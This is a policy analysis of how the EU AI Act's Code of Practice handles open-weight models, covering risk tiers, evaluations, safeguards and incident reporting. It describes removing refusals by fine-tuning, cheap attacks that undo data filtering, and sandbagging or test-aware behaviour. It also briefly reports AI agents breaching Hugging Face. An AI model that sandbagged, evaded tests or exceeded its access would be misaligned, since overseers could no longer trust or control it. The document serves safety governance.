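The provider makes its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination and the concentration of power. The provider then removes any risk that doesn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as one that isn't specific to the most advanced models.

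It must also include four risks that the Code specifies for every systemic-risk model. The Code doesn't prescribe a test for each one, so the last column gives typical examples.

| Specified risk | What it covers | What a test might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or making an attack much worse | Whether the model can find mistakes in a laboratory procedure |
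| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model | Whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Whether the model can break into a simulated network |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do | Whether people change their minds after long conversations with the model |

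A provider must include all four of these risks, even if it considers one far-fetched, but it can spend less effort on a risk that turns out to be low. For each risk on its list, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For example, a criminal group might download the weights, train away the refusals and use the model to attack hospitals.

For this analysis, the provider collects information that doesn't depend on its own model, for instance by interviewing experts, searching incident databases or checking what other models can already do. It also tests the model, works out the steps that would lead to harm in each scenario, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The provider can express this estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or only as a word such as "moderate". Allowing estimates in words is realistic because nobody has good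 statistics on attacks that have never happened, but it makes different providers' estimates hard to compare.

The Code is stricter about the tests. A model that refuses every question in a biology test scores zero, even if it could answer them all. Providers must therefore use at least state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning techniques that bring out everything a model can do, which may include fine-tuning it. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in each scenario. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

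The testers need expertise in both AI and the risk in question, shown by, for example, a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk. Each provider defines its own tiers of increasing risk, based mainly on what a model can do. For cyber offence, a provider might define one tier as explaining known attacks, the next as carrying out a simple attack unaided, and a third as breaking into a well-defended network. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the provider has to decide which capabilities would concern it before it has a model with them.

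The provider compares the model with these tiers and adds a safety margin in case tests underestimated the model, its abilities improve later, or safeguards fail.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing a model or release it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the provider must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting it, or withdrawing it from the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

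Reaching a higher tier doesn't automatically block a release, because the provider can specify safeguards that would make the risk acceptable at that tier. A closed provider can use filters and account checks, but an open-weight provider has to rely on safeguards that still work after publication, or delay publishing the weights.

### What changes for open weights

The Code requires the provider to consider how it will release the model as part of the ordinary assessment, with no separate assessment for open-weight models. The final Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 110*) keeps release strategies and removable guardrails from the December 2023 draft as factors in systemic risk. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists both as possible sources of risk. The provider must also consider software and computing power that others could foreseeably combine with the model.

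The Code's definition of a model makes the assessment more demanding, because the assessment generally has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A closed provider can keep such a version inside the company. But if someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a modest amount of training, its provider has in effect published a version without them too. The provider's assessment therefore has to show that the risk would be acceptable without those safeguards.

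The safety margin should also usually be larger for an open release, so the same test result can justify a closed release but not an open one. Suppose a hypothetical provider sets a limit of 50% on a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its model solves 38%. If it keeps the weights closed, it might expect better tools to add 5 percentage points before its next assessment, which gives 43%. If it publishes them, it must also allow for fine-tuning by strangers and several more years of better tools. If these could add another 10 points, the estimate rises to 53%, which is above the limit.

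Publication can also help defenders, and the Code lists the balance between offence and defence among the factors to consider. Security teams can run an open-weight model on their own code without sending the code to another company. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because a company can usually patch its software much faster than a government can develop and distribute a vaccine.

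### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI studied what an attacker could turn the larger one into. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), is a useful example of the elicitation that the Code requires, although OpenAI was following its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Code probably didn't apply to either model. OpenAI reported about 2.1 million H100 hours of training for the larger one, which comes to roughly 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half of peak speed, below the systemic-risk threshold.

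OpenAI considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could modify gpt-oss but couldn't train a similar model from scratch. To simulate such an attack, OpenAI trained one version of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It didn't publish these versions.

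For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four additional tests. For cybersecurity, they compared the result only with the ordinary o3.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
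|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Slightly better on one, worse on three | Clearly ahead on one, about level or slightly ahead on the others |
| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have badly understated what the model could do. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

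The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model hadn't refused the cyber tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. In the simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

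This is fairly good evidence about the model as it stood in August 2025, because OpenAI used its own training methods, which were probably better than those of most attackers. It is weaker evidence about what people could do with the same weights later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and some results were noisy.

The study would also not have been a complete assessment under the Code. It doesn't cover manipulation or self-improvement, and the Code includes self-improvement in loss-of-control risk. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they judged that the model was far from High in that area. A signatory could reach the same judgement but would have to document its reasons in its report to the AI Office.

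### Does it matter what other models can do?

OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of models already available. If people can already download equally capable weights, publishing another set may add very little risk. Wallace and colleagues thought this comparison was especially important for open models, because a developer can do little after release. Their comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, since they didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way.

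But relying on marginal risk alone is dangerous. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more capable than the last, models can eventually become very dangerous without any single large increase in capability. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend considering absolute risk too.

The AI Office seems to share this concern. Some developers' safety policies have marginal-risk clauses, which let them relax safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. At a July 2026 meeting on the Code, the AI Office told signatories that they may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. An open-weight provider therefore shouldn't expect to justify a release just because DeepSeek has released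 a similarly dangerous model.

The Code does allow one kind of comparison, with a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 lets a provider treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
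- No known difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have gone through the full process, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. There must also be no other good reason to doubt its safety.

A provider that meets the conditions can skip outside evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every specified and identified risk, it also doesn't have to update its report every six months. The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If it can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it has much less work to do on the smaller ones.

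Open weights make it easier to use another company's model as the reference. The provider must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, which outsiders rarely have when the model is closed. If the model is open-weight, the provider can download it, run the same benchmarks on it and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. The provider may still lack information about its training, so the Code requires a wider safety margin where such gaps create uncertainty.

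Llama 3.1 405B could be a suitable reference model because Meta published it in 2024. But it would only help providers whose models are no more capable, which rules out those at the frontier. It could help a provider that used a lot of compute to train a mediocre model.

A closed model is a poor reference for an open-weight one even if their benchmark scores are identical. A closed model's provider can monitor use and block accounts. Publishing the weights removes those safeguards, which could materially increase the risk. So OpenAI couldn't have relied on this rule simply by showing that gpt-oss was weaker than o3.

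If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The provider of a closed model can restrict access to it during that time. The rule is weaker for open-weight models, because a provider may learn that its model needed more testing long after people have downloaded it.

### Outside evaluators

Recital 114 allows either internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have the model tested by both their own staff and independent external evaluators. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as a welcome answer to longstanding concerns about AI companies.

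The evaluators must understand the risk they are testing for and have experience evaluating models. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. A firm that earns most of its income from the provider would presumably not qualify, but the Code doesn't say how large a share is too much. The AI Office has since held a workshop on these questions and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

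Outside evaluators have often had little time and limited access to models. The Code requires providers to give them adequate time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. An industry submission on the draft Code objected that its demands for time, computing budgets and access went far beyond current practice. That was probably true, but evaluators who only see a model that refuses their questions learn little about what it would do after someone removes the refusals.

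A provider can do without outside evaluators if its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For an open-weight model, that should mean a considerably larger safety margin.

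Publishing the weights doesn't replace the external evaluation, because the Code requires it before the model goes on the market. Mondaq reports that the AI Office's first formal information requests, in August 2026, covered independent external evaluations.

### What goes into the Model Report

The provider sets out the results in a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, normally by the time of release. The report has five main parts.

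| Part | What the provider must include |
|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, abilities, expected uses, versions and intended behaviour, including topics it should refuse |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, who or what influenced the decision, and what would make the reasoning invalid |
| Risks and safeguards | The risk estimates, all relevant test results, the safeguards and their limits, and development plans for the next six months |
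| Outside reports | Any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for not using evaluators |
| Wider changes | Anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a much cheaper training method |

The provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This lets the AI Office check, for example, whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from a software error. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

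The report must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. The second is usually more informative for an open-weight model, since anyone can try to remove the safeguards.

Providers must update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for proceeding. If the model is among their most capable, they must generally also update the report every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. The provider of an open-weight model can't assume that this exception applies just because the published weights stay the same, since other people can connect the model to new tools.

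At its July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Open-weight providers see much less of how their models are used than closed-weight providers do.

Providers must publish a summary of the report, rather than the full text, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information.

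### Should providers set their own risk tiers?

The weakest part of this process is that the provider defines the tiers, chooses the safety margin and judges its own model, all with a commercial interest in the result. A company that wants to publish a model could set its tiers high enough that the model passes. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rules. A closed provider can at least tighten its safeguards later if its tiers prove too lenient.

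The Code limits this freedom somewhat. The provider must set measurable tiers, justify them, and explain how they keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the Framework, so it can compare companies' tiers and challenge any that look too lenient. Signatories also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which makes it harder to defend a tier that is measurable but useless.

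The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting didn't respond directly to this criticism in their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said only that the work had required "difficult trade-offs" and involved "challenging legal constraints". In the earlier *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), they dropped performance indicators and asked for more precise reporting instead. They seem to have preferred making providers explain their decisions to giving them fixed targets.

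The chairs also recommended that the Commission have the chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years, with continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Companies set their own tiers, so the regulator needs enough experts to challenge those choices. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and a unit of 100 could plausibly examine that many Frameworks in detail.

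A good reason to leave fixed tiers out of the Code in 2025 was that tiers based on immature tests might have become obsolete within a year, or encouraged companies to train their models to pass those tests. The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for the four specified risks as still in development.

But this is a reason to leave the tiers to the companies only until better tests exist. The AI Office could start with common minimum tiers for biological and cyber risks, where developers already run fairly similar tests. These tiers would be particularly useful for open-weight models. If the chapter is reviewed every two years, as the chairs suggested, the first review would come in mid-2027.

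## Which safety measures survive the publication of weights?

A provider must add safeguards before releasing a model whose risks are not yet acceptable. Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice requires these safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of such pressure. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and it can work on closed models too. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further until a safeguard stops working. A provider can forbid or supervise such training only if the model is closed.

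The provider must choose its safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A safeguard that is adequate for a closed model can therefore be inadequate if the same model's weights are published.

Samwald and colleagues didn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to withstand. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them, and to consider how likely they are to become less effective. People's ability to remove safeguards matters little if the model would be acceptably safe without them. But if the decision to publish depends on a safeguard, the provider needs evidence that it will keep working for years on other people's machines.

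### The Code's examples

Measure 5.1 lists eight kinds of safeguard. They are only examples, and a provider can choose among them or use others.

| Safeguard | While only the provider runs the model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Works for some kinds of knowledge | Works until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works fairly well | Works only on services that choose to use it |
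| Training the model to refuse | Stops most users | Easy to remove |
| Staging access | Works | Ends |
| Tools for other firms | Helps firms that use them | Helps firms that use them |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Not yet available for large language models | Wouldn't cover altered copies |
| Identification and monitoring of AI agents | Depends on wide adoption | Could still work where others check |
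| Emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning visible | Mostly unproven | Users can remove or ignore them |

Input and output filters are usually separate programs that check requests and answers, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave them out. The provider can still filter requests on its own hosted version, which matters most for very large models that few people can run themselves. But other companies can host the same weights without filters.

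Refusal training changes the weights, so people who download the model also get this safeguard. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that it is fragile, seemingly because it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards developers add after the main training run have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning by an attacker. Users can also weaken such safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose.

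Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to train one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusal training is still worth doing because it prevents casual misuse of products built on the unaltered model.

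The Code also suggests tools that help other companies reduce risk. For example, Meta publishes Llama Guard, a model that other developers can use to filter requests and answers. It helps a company keep harmful answers out of its customer-service bot, but it won't stop someone who wants those answers.

Agent identification could work better because it depends on other people's systems as well as the model. A bank could refuse to deal with an AI agent without valid identification, whichever weights the agent runs on. But this would require many organisations to adopt the same checks, and it wouldn't stop someone asking a model for biological advice at home.

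Staging access means starting with a few users and admitting more as the provider learns how people use the model. The Code lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safeguard, and "initially" implies that the provider may publish the weights later.

Delaying publication of the weights gives the provider time to find problems while it can still filter requests or withdraw the model. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. A provider that first offers a model through its own servers should expect to reassess it before publishing the weights, because publication removes some of the safeguards that justified the first release.

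### How durable is data filtering?

Filtering the training data is the most promising of these safeguards for open-weight models. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns the material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take much more work than getting it to stop refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered version, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. This version did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions related to biological threats but about as well on other subjects.

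The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring back the missing knowledge, although it quickly disabled the other safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a connected search engine. Adding a second safeguard after training helped with this problem, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

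Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. A model can pick up a tendency from many sources, while a technical fact may appear in only a few documents. The Code's example of filtering concerns a tendency to give reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, so providers should be careful about relying on these results for that purpose.

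The resistance is also small in absolute terms. By the usual formula, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute used to train the model, far below the one-third at which the Commission would treat the attacker as a provider. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing if suitable data is available. By contrast, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

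Suitable data may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks cost more than $200,000 to make, including related tests, and it contained only fairly harmless material. Filtering could therefore be a serious obstacle when the missing knowledge is secret or takes an expert to assemble, but a weak one when the documents are easy to find.

### Newer results

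Several studies from 2026 have tested filtering or tried to improve it:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared ways of removing medical knowledge, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They also tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.
- Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models.
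- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

| Study | Largest model | What it took to restore the missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as after "unlearning", a safeguard added after training |
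| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 of computing in the most expensive case |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million after filtering alone |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer and did little damage to the model's general knowledge, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology. Even so, a single H100 chip running at half its peak speed could fine-tune a model of this size on 2.1 million tokens in less than half a minute. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, which is probably easier to restore than the ability to answer difficult questions. This may partly explain why their numbers are so much lower than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

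The largest language model in these studies used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, so it matters whether the results hold for larger models. The evidence on this is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more, and they think the amount required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Experiments on small models also can't rule out that a very capable model might work out some of the missing material from related science.

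In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the tamper resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models may be an artefact of how their parameters are represented. They ran only a few short attacks, so their evidence isn't conclusive, but it makes the safeguard look less dependable.

Data filtering is still worth using, since O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute for it. Some developers of biological models already filter their data. EvolutionaryScale, for example, left many viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3. But on present evidence, a provider couldn't rely on filtering alone to show that a dangerous model was safe to publish.

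### The security duty before publication

Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory decides which attackers it has to keep out. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The signatory must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, restrict who can use them, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and have people try to break in. It can replace some of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

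The duty to secure the weights lasts until the signatory publishes or securely deletes them. Theft before then could be damaging, because a thief could release the model before the provider had finished testing it or added safeguards. After publication, there is little point in guarding files that anyone can download. Article 55 doesn't mention this end point, but inferring it is a sensible interpretation.

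Publishing the weights of one version of a model presumably doesn't end a signatory's duty to protect more dangerous versions it keeps private, such as the test versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI didn't release.

The Code leaves a small gap. Someone who broke into a provider's Hugging Face account could replace the published files with a tampered model. Commitment 6 would no longer require the provider to guard against this, though most providers would want to anyway.

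A model is also exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. One company's open release can therefore end the security duty for another company's closed model.

This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, which the AI Office otherwise wants signatories to use only in exceptional circumstances. It seems reasonable here if the open model is better at everything that matters. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open competitor at most tasks and still be the best at finding software vulnerabilities. Since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, they shouldn't claim the exemption for such a model.

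### Does the duty rule out some open releases?

Suppose a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and its provider would find that risk unacceptable without safeguards. Under the Code, the provider could publish the weights only if its safeguards would withstand fine-tuning by the people likely to misuse the model. No known safeguard comes close to meeting this standard, so the provider would have to keep the weights closed.

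Qureshi and colleagues similarly interpret Article 55 as requiring providers to reduce the risk that releasing a model makes biological weapons easier to develop. They say that restricting who can access the model would be "a typical mitigation", but a provider can't do this if it publishes the weights.

Neither the Act nor the Code bans open-weight systemic-risk models. The Code clearly allows for some signatories publishing them, since it ends the security duty once the weights are published and lists public download as one way to give outside evaluators access. A provider can publish a very capable model if the risks would be acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards.

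So the Code in effect prevents signatories from openly releasing models above some level of danger. That level depends on each provider's own risk tiers, and it could rise if researchers develop more durable safeguards or if society becomes better at preventing the harm. Özcan and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies that make DNA to order should screen requests more rigorously. If this made dangerous material much harder to obtain, a model's biological knowledge would be less useful to an attacker, and a provider might be able to justify publishing the model.

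### Can openness itself reduce risk?

Supporters of open release object that this reasoning ignores the benefits of publication. Independent researchers can examine published weights without the provider's permission. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the *Deep Ignorance* results because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. Open weights also let start-ups, universities and governments use AI without depending on a few companies, and the Code includes concentration of power among its examples of risks.

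These are real benefits, but the Code limits how much they can count. A signatory must find each identified risk acceptable, as well as the overall risk. It therefore can't justify an unacceptable risk of biological attacks by arguing that publication makes power less concentrated. It could more plausibly argue that publication reduces the same risk it increases, for example because open weights also help people defend against cyberattacks.

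The research argument is also strongest for models that aren't especially dangerous. Scientists can learn a lot about safeguards from a model with 7 billion parameters, as these studies show. For the most dangerous models, a provider could instead give selected researchers access on its own premises or through its servers. But the provider would then choose the researchers and decide what they may do, so it might turn away its harshest critics.

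### Proposals for tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue that openness should be treated as a matter of degree. Under their proposal, developers would decide how openly to release a model based on a rigorous risk assessment, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. In a later article, they suggest that developers might eventually give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes, much as medical databases restrict access to patient records.

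Some newer training methods could make this easier. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model's parameters during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and give the complete model only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. But attackers might still be able to teach the public version what it lacks, as they can with a filtered model.

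Özcan and colleagues mainly object to leaving release decisions to individual developers. If one company withholds a model because it considers the model too dangerous, the public gains little safety when another publishes an equally dangerous one after minimal testing. According to their article, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of OpenAI's release, without presenting comparable evaluations. They therefore want shared standards for when an open release is justified, which the Code doesn't set.

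The case for withholding weights is convincing for the most capable models, because publication is irreversible, while a developer that withholds weights can still publish them later. But access limited to verified users would be hard to maintain. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly online. Under the Code, a signatory that shared weights this way would still have the security duty, because it hadn't made them publicly available. It would also have to protect copies on many other organisations' computers, which is much harder than protecting its own.

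## How can a provider report incidents involving a model it no longer controls?

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Most incidents involving an open-weight model will happen after publication, on computers the provider can't monitor.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, a provider must report when the "development or use" of its model causes a serious incident despite its efforts to prevent one. Under the Code of Practice, "use" means use by anyone, including someone unknown to the provider who downloaded a copy.

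The provider still has to prepare before release. The Code explains that relevant information is often scattered and that some of it may disappear before a provider learns of an incident, so signatories commit to setting up their tracking and reporting processes in advance. An open-weight provider could, for example, include a reporting address with the model files, because it usually won't know who has downloaded them.

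### Which incidents are serious enough?

As the law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes it, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

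The Code also makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable. A provider that hasn't signed it could argue that it only has to report a breach if it leads to one of the four outcomes.

In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance on serious incidents, with definitions and practical examples, but only for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft does not address Article 55(1)(c). No equivalent guidance for systemic-risk models appears to exist.

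The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

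Lawyers also disagree about whether providers must report incidents that happen during testing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 probably didn't have to be reported, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The recital's reference to development supports reporting, though a recital can't override an article. This dispute matters less once a provider has published the weights, because the model is then on the market.

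### The deadlines

Signatories of the Code must send an initial report within a fixed time, except in exceptional circumstances.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due after the provider becomes aware of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
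| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code doesn't explicitly say that the reporting period also starts with this suspicion, but that seems the sensible reading. Otherwise a provider could delay its report by putting off its investigation.

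After the initial report, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years. For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay".

Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this principle to data breach notification under the GDPR, and says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

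### What the provider can still see

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack in which the attackers had used its AI agents (cited as an example in Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*). Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the model's developer would have had no logs to search.

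Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release and gives eleven examples of how. Two are of little use when the weights are on other people's machines. Logging inputs and outputs works mainly on the provider's own service, and the example about monitoring hidden reasoning explicitly concerns models whose weights aren't public. The provider can still use the other nine, but most depend on what other people notice or choose to reveal.

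The provider can search software repositories for altered copies, check known malware for signs of its model, and read forums and social media to learn how people use it. Repositories are probably the most useful source, since people who remove a model's refusals often say so in the copy's name, but searching them won't find a copy that a criminal group keeps private. Malware may contain prompts or a model's name, but if it sends requests to a server the attackers control, the provider may not be able to tell which model answers them.

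The provider can also offer feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws. Measure 9.1 requires it to review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. The provider must also tell modifiers, downstream firms and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents to it or to the authorities. But the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

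To help with monitoring, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its visible reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can satisfy this, but the provider must separately arrange access to any unpublished version that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators may need to rent expensive machines to run a very large model, and the Code doesn't specify who pays for them.

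The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market", so a provider that deletes its official upload could claim it no longer has to monitor the copies. It would still have to report incidents, because that commitment covers the model's entire life. The AI Office may clarify what it expects, since, according to Mondaq, its first formal information requests in August 2026 also concerned monitoring after release.

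### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a signatory publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model. Someone fine-tunes a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests and uploads it under a new name. A criminal group runs this altered copy on rented machines and uses it to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the way to another hospital.

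| Day | What happens | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The group attacks the hospital | Nothing |
| 1 | The patient dies, and newspapers report the attack | That criminals attacked a hospital |
| 20 | Investigators find a rented server with the altered copy still on it | Nothing more |
| 26 | The investigators write to the provider's reporting address | That the attackers may have used its model |
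| 29 | The provider compares the files with its own weights | That the copy comes from its model |

The reporting period most sensibly starts on day 26, when the investigators' message gives the provider good reason for suspicion. The deadline is then day 31 for the cybersecurity breach and day 36 for the death. If the attack also counts as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline is day 28. The disruption could be irreversible even if a hospital restores its records from backups, because patients have still missed treatment. The safest course is to report by day 28, before the comparison is finished.

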